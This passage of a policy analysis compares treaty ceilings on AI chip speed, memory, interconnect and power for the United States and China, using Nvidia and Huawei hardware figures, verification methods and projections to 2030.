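Scher and Thiergart propose an interconnect limit for a different purpose: to leave a country's chips in use but make them nearly useless for large training runs. Operators would wire the chips into pods of 128, with fast links inside each pod and a connection of only 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s) to anything outside. That is enough bandwidth for a pod to receive questions and send answers as text, but too little for it to easily join a training run, which would require exchanging far larger gradients.

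Inspectors could check the wiring with cameras and visits, without seeing any code, data or model. Operators might have to put each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, to rule out hidden transmitters. Loading Llama 3.1 405B over the slow connection would take 75 days, so the plan includes a physical switch that would allow a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. Scher and Thiergart rate the scheme as highly feasible and think developers could have it ready in less than two years.

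Scher and Thiergart base the limit of 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s) on two estimates. They calculate that a pod answering questions with Llama takes in text at up to 85 KB/s, while ordinary data-parallel training needs 131 GB/s, about 1.5 million times as much. Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication, so Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheater could cut the traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 MB/s. The limit would then make training about 100 times slower.

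The assumed 10,000-fold cut combines two methods. In the first, DiLoCo, each pod trains alone for many steps before sharing its changes. Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training with 500 steps between exchanges in a model of 150 million parameters. In a model of 1.1 billion parameters, Jaghouar and colleagues found slightly worse results at 125 steps and worse still at 500. The second method compresses the gradients, which Wang and colleagues shrank 117-fold without harming performance. Scher and Thiergart multiply the two savings, taking each as about 100-fold. They admit that this is imprecise, partly because the compression result comes from fine-tuning a model that was already trained.

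It is hard to say which way the estimate errs. Both DiLoCo experiments used models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and the two savings may not multiply fully at Llama's scale. On the other hand, all these results date from 2024 or earlier, and the methods have had two more years to improve. The slowdown depends directly on how far developers can cut the traffic:

| Cut in traffic | Speed each pod needs | Slowdown at 125 KB/s |
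|---|---|---|
| None | 131 GB/s | about 1 million times |
| 10,000-fold | 13.1 MB/s | about 100 times |
| 100,000-fold | 1.3 MB/s | about 10 times |
| 1 million-fold | 131 KB/s | almost none |

Another hundredfold improvement would therefore make the limit completely ineffective. Pipeline parallelism looks like less of a threat to the limit. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, even with compressed traffic, a model spread over many pods would process about 1,250 tokens per second, roughly 2,000 times slower than Llama's training run.

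The scheme can slow training by a factor of about 100 at most, because a cheater can always train on one pod alone. The Llama run used about 128 pods' worth of chips, which would together do little more than one isolated pod if slowed by a factor of 100. The size and speed of a pod therefore matter as much as its outside connection, and the two countries' chips differ in these too. The following times assume FP8 and 50% utilisation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

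| Isolated pod of 128 chips | Speed, H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950, announced | 65 | 6 months |
| Nvidia H100 | 128 | 3 months |
| Nvidia B300 | 291 | 40 days |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,130 | 10 days |

Scher and Thiergart chose a pod size of 128 chips with the H100 in mind. A pod of 128 Rubins could exceed the prohibited training size in under two weeks without exchanging gradients with any other pod. Setting the pod's size in H100-equivalents would treat the countries more evenly, allowing about 14 Rubins or 253 Ascend 950s. The Chinese pod would have far more memory, so it could train a larger model.

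Faster hardware and leaner models can also push a pod's inference traffic above the limit. At the prefill rate that Zuo and colleagues measured, a pod of 128 Ascend 910Cs would take in about 860,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 1.8 MB/s, or 15 times the proposed limit. If inspectors raised the limit to allow this traffic, the estimated slowdown for Llama-style training would shrink from about 100 times to 7. Compressing the text would reduce the traffic, and Scher and Thiergart think a token could take less than one bit. Pods that produce images or video would need separate rules.

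The occasional fast connection looks less dangerous for ordinary training than for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the successful ones. In ordinary training, a pod could exchange all its gradients in seconds at each connection, but it would take about 28,000 training steps in the 48 hours between connections, more than 50 times the longest interval in the experiments above. In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts is inference, so the pods could do it within the limit and collect an updated model at the next fast connection. Scher and Thiergart warn that if generating data came to account for most of the cost of training, interconnect limits might hardly slow training.

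## A ceiling on electric power

Chips, memory and optical links all run on electricity, so a ceiling on power would limit all of them at once, and a maker could not avoid it by relabelling its memory. An equal ceiling would favour American operators, because Nvidia's systems do more arithmetic per watt than Huawei's. For now the difference matters little to Chinese operators, because a shortage of chips limits them long before a shortage of electricity would.

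### Power per unit of computing

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that a CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts and a GB200 NVL72 draws 145, including networking and storage. Huawei's system draws 1.87 watts for each TFLOP/s at BF16, 2.3 times as much as Nvidia's 0.81. Patel and colleagues calculate a ratio of 2.5 because they use a slightly lower power figure for Nvidia's rack. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* also reports about 560 kilowatts for Huawei's system, but all three articles rely on SemiAnalysis' research, so they amount to one estimate.

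The gap is smaller for memory. Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 1.8 to 1.9 times as much power per TB/s of memory bandwidth, but only 1.1 to 1.2 times as much per terabyte of capacity. The capacity figure is lower because the CloudMatrix has so much memory for its speed that its high power draw is spread over many more gigabytes.

Both companies have since published power figures for newer systems. Huawei lists about 100 kilowatts for one Atlas 950 cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs and a maximum of 14.5 kilowatts for the eight-chip Atlas 650E server. Nvidia rates the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips and 36 Vera host processors, at 227 kilowatts. The next table divides each system's power by its dense speed.

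| System | Power | Watts per TFLOP/s, BF16 | Eight-bit | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 559 kW | 1.87 | 0.96 | – |
| Atlas 950, one cabinet | about 100 kW | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.88 |
| Atlas 650E | 14.5 kW | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 145 kW | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

*Eight-bit means INT8 for the CloudMatrix and FP8 for the others. The Atlas 950 row leaves out the equipment that links cabinets to each other.*

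For the same rated speed, the Atlas 950 needs four times as much power as Vera Rubin at BF16 and more than nine times as much at FP8.

The Atlas 950 also looks less efficient than the older CloudMatrix. Part of the difference may come from how the power figures were produced, because Huawei's 100 kilowatts could be the most that the cabinet can draw, while the CloudMatrix figure is an outside estimate. But the chips also appear less efficient. Each 950DT has about 62% of a 910C's sixteen-bit speed, yet its share of its system's power is slightly larger, at 1.56 kilowatts compared with 1.46. The 950DT also has faster memory and links, which draw power without adding FLOP/s.

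According to the cabinet's specifications, Huawei runs the 950DT chip about 14% faster there than in its eight-chip server, but each chip has the same 96 GB of memory. The large systems therefore do not have the 144 GB version that Huawei announced.

### Where the extra power goes

Part of the gap comes from manufacturing. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's leading process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Smaller transistors generally take less energy to switch. TSMC made most of the 910C's dies, but on a 7-nanometre process that was already several years old.

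Doing the same computation with weaker chips also takes more of them, and each one comes with its own memory, power conversion and share of a host processor. Connecting them takes more switches and optical modules, which also use power.

The chips probably account for most of the gap, even though the CloudMatrix has 6,912 optical modules. If each module drew 10 watts, a high estimate, together they would use 69 kilowatts, or about an eighth of the total. Without them, the system would still use 1.6 watts per TFLOP/s, twice the American figure. Huawei can therefore save only some power with better optical parts, as it has tried to do in the Atlas 960E.

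That part will change slowly. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only 20%, and TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

### Nvidia's efficiency claims

Epoch AI attributes to Nvidia the claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, but the figure comes from a SemiAnalysis article, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). SemiAnalysis calculated it from tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on a pre-production rack, and says it has not verified CoreWeave's numbers. CoreWeave is also a partner of Nvidia's, so the result is best treated like Nvidia's own claim.

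The tests measured how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 produced per megawatt, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Rubin's lead over a GB300 rack running July 2026 software grew with the speed delivered to each user. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at 200. The 5.4 figure is for 300 tokens per second, a speed at which the GB300 can barely serve the model.

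Nvidia advertises a tenfold gain from the same tests. That figure compares Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software, at the speed where the difference is largest. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt for AI agents, whose inputs can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

These gains are larger than the rated speeds would suggest. Rubin is rated to do 2.2 times as much arithmetic per watt as the GB200 at FP8 and FP4, and hardly any more at BF16. The larger gains probably come from faster memory and links, and they matter for services that must answer each user very quickly. Negotiators estimating the effect of a power ceiling would do better to start from a factor of about two and raise it for particular kinds of work.

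### How much fits in a gigawatt

Suppose a ceiling limited each country to one gigawatt of computing equipment, not counting power for cooling. The table shows what a country could run under that ceiling if it used only one type of system.

| System | Chips | H100-equivalents | Memory, million GB | Memory bandwidth, million TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 690,000 | 540,000 | 88 | 2.2 |
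| Atlas 950 | 640,000 | 300,000 | 61 | 2.6 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 500,000 | 1.3 million | 95 | 4.0 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 320,000 | 2.8 million | 91 | 6.1 |

For a side already limited by the ceiling, the second column also shows how much computing speed another gigawatt would add. With each side's newest system, that gigawatt would give the United States about nine times as much computing speed as it would give China. The two sides are far closer in memory per gigawatt, and the bandwidth gap is 2.4 times. A power ceiling would therefore hurt China most in training and least in work that mainly needs enough memory to store a large model.

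TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a site that illustrates the difference in power use between Huawei and Nvidia hardware. A cluster of 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips would draw 250 megawatts at the Atlas 950's power per chip. About 117 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks would match its rated FP8 speed and draw 27 megawatts.

The United States would still reach a shared ceiling first. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 needs roughly 2 gigawatts, if each 950PR, including overheads, draws twice its 600-watt rating. Nvidia's needs about 13 gigawatts, assuming its 5.9 million chips are all B300s and Rubins in the proportion that gives Epoch AI's total of 23 million H100-equivalents. If a treaty let each country add another 10 gigawatts, China would take about five years to use its share at Huawei's current pace, while American companies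 would take nine months if they bought everything Nvidia made. Each country's 10 gigawatts would power 4.4 million H100-equivalents in China and about 18 million in the United States.

### What each country has to spare

China could easily supply its share. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it had added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole American grid has, and that it faced "just silicon constraints". According to official statistics, China added about 430 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States about 50. Much of this capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce only a fraction of their rated capacity, and the totals cover every use of electricity, not only data centres. Complete figures for 2026 are not yet available, but the 2 gigawatts for Huawei's 2026 chips would be less than half a percent of what China added in 2024. The 13 gigawatts for Nvidia's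 would be about a quarter of what the United States added that year, although many of those chips go to other countries.

Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the average price in China fell from about $91 per megawatt-hour in 2022 to $56 in some regions in 2025. At $56, running DeepSeek's 250 megawatts for a year would cost around $120 million. At the September 2026 price of $37,000 each, the chips would cost $5.9 billion. Even if Huawei doubled the chips' efficiency, DeepSeek's annual savings on electricity would be only about 1% of the chips' price.

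Despite its cheap power, China does not have the largest data centres. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One would expect such a gap if chips, rather than power, limit the size of China's data centres.

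In the United States, a shortage of power often delays construction. Utilities can take years to connect a large new site, and buyers of large gas turbines, which would let a site generate its own electricity, also face long waits. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power. Nvidia tells customers in its technical documentation that site power is constrained, and it sells software for fitting more chips into the same power supply. Nvidia has an interest in that message, but it would have little reason to promote it to customers who had power to spare.

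Power probably isn't the only limit, or even the main one. If it were, unsold chips would be piling up and chipmakers would have little reason to compete for parts. Instead, Nvidia's estimated sales are rising from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026, and the company is still short of memory. Operators can also afford to pay much more for electricity. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin costs $3.57 an hour in total. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 3.5 kilowatts would account for about a tenth of that, so an operator could pay double for on-site generation and still do much better than by leaving the chip idle.

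Both kinds of evidence make sense if power limits how soon a particular site can open, while chip supply limits how much computing the country can add over several years. In that case, a treaty ceiling set above what American utilities can deliver in the next year or two would not constrain the United States at first. It would start to do so once the delays eased, and would mainly remove the benefit of building more power plants. In China, the ceiling would make plentiful power scarce, but only after Chinese companies had enough chips to reach the limit.

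### China's efficiency rules and power subsidies

In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, was advising companies to use chips that met strict energy-efficiency standards in new and expanded data centres. Nvidia's H20, then the most capable chip the company could sell in China, did not meet those standards.

The H20 fails such a test because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to comply with American export controls, which at the time restricted that speed much more tightly than memory. The chip does only 148 TFLOP/s at BF16 on 400 watts, or 2.7 watts per TFLOP/s, compared with 0.7 for the H100. The CloudMatrix uses less power per TFLOP/s than the H20, even with its networking included. But the H20 reads memory at 4 TB/s, so it uses 100 watts per TB/s, half as much as the H100. A rule based on memory bandwidth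 would have ranked the H20 among the most efficient chips on the market, and it is a good chip for producing answers.

The effect of the advice on the efficiency standard is hard to isolate because other policies also affected H20 sales in 2025. In April, the American government began requiring a licence for the chip, which stopped sales. It allowed sales again that summer, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security.

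In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres, but only if they used Chinese chips. Technology companies had complained that these chips, which are less efficient, cost more to run.

The electricity subsidy is small compared with the price of the hardware. At DeepSeek's planned site, halving the electricity bill would save about $60 million a year, while the chips would cost $5.9 billion. The subsidy may matter more to operators who bought cheaper chips or pay higher rates. But it suggests that local officials would rather use more electricity than depend on Nvidia, a choice that would be harder to sustain if China were short of power.

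Huawei is still pursuing efficiency. *Tokens per watt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company launched a data-centre design that can support the grid as well as draw from it, along with a measure it calls "tokens per watt". This measure would suit a memory-rich chip better than FLOP/s per watt does.

### Where to put the meter

A treaty would have to specify where power is measured. The limit could apply to the combined power ratings of the chips, the power drawn by the racks of computing equipment, or the power drawn by the whole facility, including cooling.

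Power ratings are the easiest figures to add up but the least reliable. Nvidia warns in its documentation that thermal design power, the usual rating for a chip or rack, is meant for planning power and cooling and does not predict how much power a real workload will use. Companies also rate their products differently, as the Huawei figures show.

Metering only the computing equipment gives the fairest comparison between chips. A meter on the whole facility is simpler to install, but it also counts the power used for cooling. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. A 100-megawatt site has 67 megawatts for computing at a PUE of 1.5 and 83 megawatts, a quarter more, at a PUE of 1.2. A ceiling on whole facilities would therefore favor sites with cold climates and efficient cooling.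 Nvidia designed the Rubin rack to accept cooling water at 45 °C. In a climate like Ireland's, a site would need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while a site in Arizona would need it for much of the year.

Operators can also fit more chips within the same power limit by running them more slowly. Nvidia lists 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling, even though the rack is rated at 3.15 kilowatts per chip before cooling. The site can hold that many because Nvidia's software caps the chips' power and moves unused allowance between racks, which Nvidia says allows up to 40% more chips. Without the software, the site would hold about 29,000.

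Nvidia's specification for the site lists 700,000 PFLOP/s at FP8, which assumes that all 40,000 chips run at their full rated speed. They probably can't all do so within 100 megawatts. An inspector who used this figure to convert a power limit into a speed limit would overstate what the site can do in heavy training, where Nvidia expects the software to free less power. Saving power this way also favours a country with chips to spare, because it means buying more hardware and using each piece less.

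The treaty would also have to choose whether to limit capacity or energy. Capacity, in megawatts, is the most power a site can draw at once. Energy, in megawatt-hours, is what it uses over a period. One gigawatt running all year uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours, the same as two gigawatts running for six months. Under a ceiling on annual energy, a country could therefore own twice the hardware it could run all year, keep it switched off for six months, and then do a large training run in half the time. A ceiling on capacity would prevent this if it covered idle equipment. It would also have to cover batteries and on-site generators. Huawei's new design includes large-scale storage, which could let a site use more power than its grid connection supplies for a few hours, though not for the weeks that a training run takes.

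### What an outsider can see

Power has a practical advantage over the other three quantities because signs of its use are visible from outside a building. A large site needs power lines and a substation, or its own generators, and nearly all the electricity it uses leaves as heat. Nobody can determine a chip's memory capacity or number format from outside.

Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a 10-megawatt site could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. It would need an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such an array would stand out on a building that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. They base their 10-megawatt detection limit on a satellite study whose automatic classifier missed all four data centres smaller than that.

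Utility records are a second source, if the host country shares them. Unlike an office or a shop, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The United States had 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an estimated 10.3 gigawatts between them. The records can show inspectors where to look, but inspectors would have to visit a site to establish what is inside. Records also become less useful as sites get smaller. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

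Deliberate hiding makes all this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think someone could conceal a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they do not rule out 100,000, though that would be difficult. Putting the site underground or on a smelter's grounds might provide an innocent explanation for its power lines and heat.

A site's power use is also a poor measure of how much computing it can do. Ten megawatts of equipment could provide 3,000 H100-equivalents in Atlas 950 cabinets or 28,000 in Vera Rubin racks. If inspectors can reliably find only sites above 10 megawatts, the largest American site they might miss would have about nine times the computing speed of the largest Chinese one. That difference will grow if Nvidia's chips continue to improve faster than Huawei's. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for a lower detection threshold in the United States, but satellites are of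 little help below 10 megawatts, so inspectors would need utility records or access to the buildings.

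## All four ceilings together

If a treaty set all four ceilings at once, each country's fleet could grow only until it reached one of them. Suppose each country's ceilings equal what 100 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks use: 18,000 PFLOP/s at BF16, 1,340 TB of memory, 6,480 TB/s of one-way link speed and 14.5 megawatts of power. The United States would then reach all four ceilings together, at exactly 100 racks. China, using Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, would reach some ceilings much earlier than others.

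### Ceilings that fit an American cluster

| Ceiling | Amount allowed | One CloudMatrix uses | Systems that fit | Their speed, as a share of the American total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 18,000 PFLOP/s | 300 PFLOP/s | 60 | 100% |
| Links | 6,480 TB/s | 150 TB/s | 43 | 72% |
| Memory | 1,340 TB | 49 TB | 27 | 45% |
| Power | 14.5 MW | 559 kW | 26 | 43% |

*Systems are rounded to the nearest whole one. Shares use the unrounded numbers.*

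When both countries face the same four ceilings, China reaches the power ceiling before the other three, at about 26 systems, which have 43% of the total American computing speed. At the power ratio of 4.1 that Patel and colleagues use, only 24 systems would fit, with 41% of the American total.

Removing the ceilings one by one, from the bottom of the table up, shows how much each constrains China. Without the power ceiling, the memory ceiling limits China to 45%. Without the power and memory ceilings, the link ceiling limits it to 72%. With only the speed ceiling left, the two countries are equal.

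Removing the power ceiling alone gains China only two percentage points, because China then soon hits the memory ceiling. Removing only the memory ceiling or only the link ceiling gains nothing. To get from 43% to 72%, China would need both 66% more power and 58% more memory.

China's shadow price for power is about 540 PFLOP/s per extra megawatt, but only for the first 0.7 megawatts. China would then reach the memory ceiling, and more power would add no computing capacity. The United States is at all four ceilings at once, so raising only one would not let it add a rack.

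If China used the CloudMatrix and the United States used the NVL72, China could at most match the United States in BF16 speed under any set of shared ceilings on these four quantities. The CloudMatrix uses more memory, link speed and power per PFLOP/s than the NVL72, so if a Chinese fleet of a given speed fits under the ceilings, an American fleet of the same speed must fit too.

### Ceilings that fit a Chinese cluster

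China gets that tie if the ceilings match what 100 CloudMatrix systems use.

| Ceiling | Amount allowed | NVL72 racks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 30,000 PFLOP/s | 167 |
| Links | 15,000 TB/s | 232 |
| Memory | 4,900 TB | 367 |
| Power | 55.9 MW | 386 |

The ceiling on computing speed now limits the United States to 167 racks. Both countries have 30,000 PFLOP/s, but the American racks use only 43% of the permitted power, 45% of the memory and 72% of the link speed. The other three ceilings don't constrain the United States unless its designers find a use for the spare allowance.

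The tie is in arithmetic speed, but memory bandwidth often matters more when a model is producing answers. The 100 CloudMatrix systems can read memory at about 123,000 TB/s, compared with 96,000 TB/s for the 167 racks, which would put China 28% ahead. Under the American-shaped ceilings, China would have 55% of the American bandwidth, compared with 43% of the American arithmetic speed. A government that cared mainly about running existing models would therefore judge both treaties differently from one that cared mainly about training new ones.

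### The newest systems

The performance gap between Huawei's Atlas 950 and Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 is much larger. Huawei lists 58.8 PFLOP/s at FP8 for one Atlas 950 cabinet of 64 chips, while Nvidia lists 1,260 PFLOP/s for one Rubin rack of 72. The next table uses two sets of ceilings, the first equal to what 100 Rubin racks use and the second to what 100 Atlas cabinets use.

| Ceiling | 100 Rubin racks use | Atlas cabinets that fit | 100 Atlas cabinets use | Rubin racks that fit |
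|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, if counted at FP8 | 126,000 PFLOP/s | 2,143 | 5,880 PFLOP/s | 4.7 |
| Speed, if counted at BF16 | 28,800 PFLOP/s | 926 | 3,110 PFLOP/s | 10.8 |
| Memory | 2,070 TB | 337 | 614 TB | 30 |
| Power | 22.7 MW | 227 | 10 MW | 44 |
| Links | 10,800 TB/s | 201 | 5,400 TB/s | 50 |

Under the Rubin-sized ceilings, China is limited to 201 cabinets, which have 9% of the American speed at FP8 and 22% at BF16. Dropping the link ceiling would raise China's FP8 share to 11%, and dropping the power ceiling as well would raise it to 16%. China could match the United States only if the treaty also dropped the memory ceiling, and it would then need more than 2,100 cabinets.

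China now reaches the ceiling on links first, rather than the ceiling on power, because the 950DT has faster links than the 910C but does less 16-bit arithmetic.

China would reach the link ceiling only slightly before the power ceiling, though, and small corrections would reverse the order. Huawei's power figure is for a compute cabinet, but the full design also has one communication cabinet for every four compute cabinets, according to Techzine's *Huawei Unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. If each communication cabinet drew more than about 52 kilowatts, China would run out of power before links. The American rack's power is also adjustable, with settings of about 190 and 230 kilowatts, according to Hashrate Index. If negotiators based the ceiling on the lower setting, power would limit China to 190 cabinets.

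With the ceilings reversed, fewer than five Rubin racks use all of the FP8 speed allowance, but only about a tenth of the permitted power and links and a sixth of the permitted memory.

Estimates for one Huawei data centre give some support to the idea that a power ceiling would constrain the company's new chips more than its old ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, using the 910B and 910C. A building due in 2028 should add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, using the 950DT. These estimates aren't fully independent evidence, because Epoch AI bases them on chip specifications as well as satellite images of the cooling equipment.

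### Equal ceilings for whole countries

Equal national ceilings would work quite differently from the examples above because the two countries' real fleets differ so much in size. The size of China's fleet is uncertain, since the ownership figures that give it about a million H100-equivalents leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a fleet of about 2 million. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the smuggled amount is between 290,000 and 1.6 million, so the total could be from 1.6 million to 2.9 million.

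The five largest American owners have 14 million, so the United States is ahead by a factor of 5 to 9 on these figures, compared with 14 when smuggling is left out. Customs records suggest a similar ratio of 7 to 1, with 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China. China may still have more than anyone has found. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat a separate set of figures on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because it covers only systems that Epoch AI could verify.

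China's share of the world's AI computing appears larger when measured by power use than by speed. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 11% in gigawatts, citing the same ownership database that gives China just over 5% of the speed. These figures imply that the average Chinese chip uses about twice as much power for its speed as the world average, which roughly matches the CloudMatrix comparison. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026. China's share would be a little over one gigawatt, and the American share perhaps seven.

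If the ceilings were anywhere near the American level, then, China would be well below all of them. Nobody appears to have published national totals for memory or link speed, so we can use annual production to estimate how low the ceilings would have to be to constrain China. Suppose the treaty limits how much each country may add in a year and, for simplicity, that the United States buys all of Nvidia's output and China buys all of Huawei's.

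| Quantity added in 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei | Level at which an equal ceiling starts to bind China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 23 million H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 4% of Nvidia's output |
| Memory | 1.7 billion GB | 182 million GB | 11% |
| Power | 13 GW | 2 GW | 15% |
| Links | 6.2 million TB/s | 1.2 million TB/s | 19% |

*Nvidia's link total assumes the mix of B300s and Rubins that matches its speed total.*

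If negotiators lowered all four ceilings together from Nvidia's level, only the United States would add less computing power at first. The ceiling on links would be the first to limit China, when all four reached 19% of Nvidia's output. By then the United States would be adding about 4.5 million H100-equivalents a year instead of 23 million, and the ratio of American to Chinese additions would have fallen from 26:1 to 5:1.

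Lowering the ceilings further would not narrow the ratio any more, because the amount each country could add would fall by the same proportion. At 10% of Nvidia's output, for instance, the United States could add 2.3 million H100-equivalents and China about 450,000. China would have to change its chips or the mix of ceilings to narrow the ratio below 5 to 1.

These levels depend on uncertain production estimates, but the uncertainty is far too small for a ceiling at the American level to constrain China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If Huawei's output were 1.5 times the estimate, links would start to bind at 29% of Nvidia's output instead of 19%. McGuire reaches a similar conclusion by counting machines. Even with very generous assumptions about Huawei's production, it could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems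 by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable racks. The power needed for that many GB200 racks would run about 78,000 CloudMatrix systems.

An equal ceiling on additions would also tighten quickly for American companies unless it rose over time. New AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a ceiling set at American companies' 2026 purchases would be well below what they wanted to buy in 2027.

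### Freezes and equal percentage cuts

A freeze would set each country's ceilings at what it already has. If the United States has seven times China's computing power on the day of signing, it would keep that lead. An equal percentage cut would preserve the same ratio at a lower level if each country cut evenly across its fleet. Unlike an equal national ceiling, both approaches would make all four ceilings bind both countries from the first day.

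The ratio holds only until somebody replaces a chip. Suppose the United States has 100 GB200 racks and wants to exchange them for Vera Rubin racks under frozen ceilings. A Rubin rack uses between 1.5 and 1.7 times as much of every capped quantity, if inspectors count speed at BF16:

| Frozen ceiling | Rubin racks that fit in place of 100 GB200 racks |
|---|---|
| Links | 60 |
| Speed at BF16 | 62 |
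| Power | 64 |
| Memory | 65 |

With 60 Rubin racks, the country's BF16 speed would be 4% lower than before, but its FP8 speed would more than double, from 36,000 to 75,600 PFLOP/s. A treaty that counted speed at FP8 would prevent this by allowing only 28 Rubin racks.

Upgrading would reduce China's total computing speed. Suppose it has 10 CloudMatrix systems and wants to replace them with Atlas 950 cabinets. The frozen link ceiling allows only 28 cabinets, which together have 29% of the old systems' BF16 speed. If Huawei slowed the links, China could install 56 cabinets before running out of power, but these would still have only 58% of the old speed. The percentages are nearly the same for eight-bit speed.

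Chinese operators would do better to keep their 910Cs running as long as possible. But Huawei is running out of the foreign parts those chips need, so it may be unable to replace chips that fail. A freeze that looked even-handed when it was signed could leave China with a shrinking fleet unless its next chips needed less power and link speed for the same amount of computation.

Percentage cuts raise a further problem because a country chooses what to switch off. Suppose a fleet uses half of its chip power for H100s and half for B300s. If the treaty halved only power, the owner could switch off every H100 and keep 57% of the speed. Halving all four quantities would limit this fleet more than halving any one of them. The B300s have about two-thirds of the fleet's memory, so the owner would have to switch off some of those too.

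### From 2026 to 2028

China's main shortage is likely to change while a treaty is in force. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, leaving out the stockpile, smuggling and slower memory. It splits Nvidia's lead into two differences, how much usable memory each company gets and how much its chips can do per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
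|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing speed per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Total computing speed** | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per GB | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | 71 times | 32 times |

With 11 times as much memory as China and 9 times the speed per gigabyte, the United States would have about 100 times the total speed. China's memory makers would close most of the gap in memory supply, but Nvidia's move to Rubin Ultra would undo much of the benefit to China.

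Under a treaty, a memory ceiling would therefore become both more relevant to China and more damaging to it. In 2026, an equal ceiling on new HBM would limit Huawei's domestic supply only if it were set as low as about 1.4% of Nvidia's level, but by 2028 it would do so at about 9%. Once the ceiling did limit that supply, each extra gigabyte of allowance would give China only a ninth as much additional computing speed as it would give the United States.

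In one Epoch AI scenario for 2028, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supply, giving it about as much HBM as Nvidia. Huawei would then produce around 11 million H100-equivalents, only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls this much smuggling implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion, but the arithmetic is the same if the extra memory comes from Chinese factories.

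The projection for 2030 is rougher. If China's memory industry expands faster than analysts expect, Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. At the chip size it assumes, those chips would need about 1.1 to 1.7 billion GB of HBM, and the top of that range equals Nvidia's total for 2026. An annual memory ceiling fixed at Nvidia's 2026 level could therefore start to limit China around 2030, while a speed ceiling fixed at the 2026 level of 23 million H100-equivalents would still be too high to do so.

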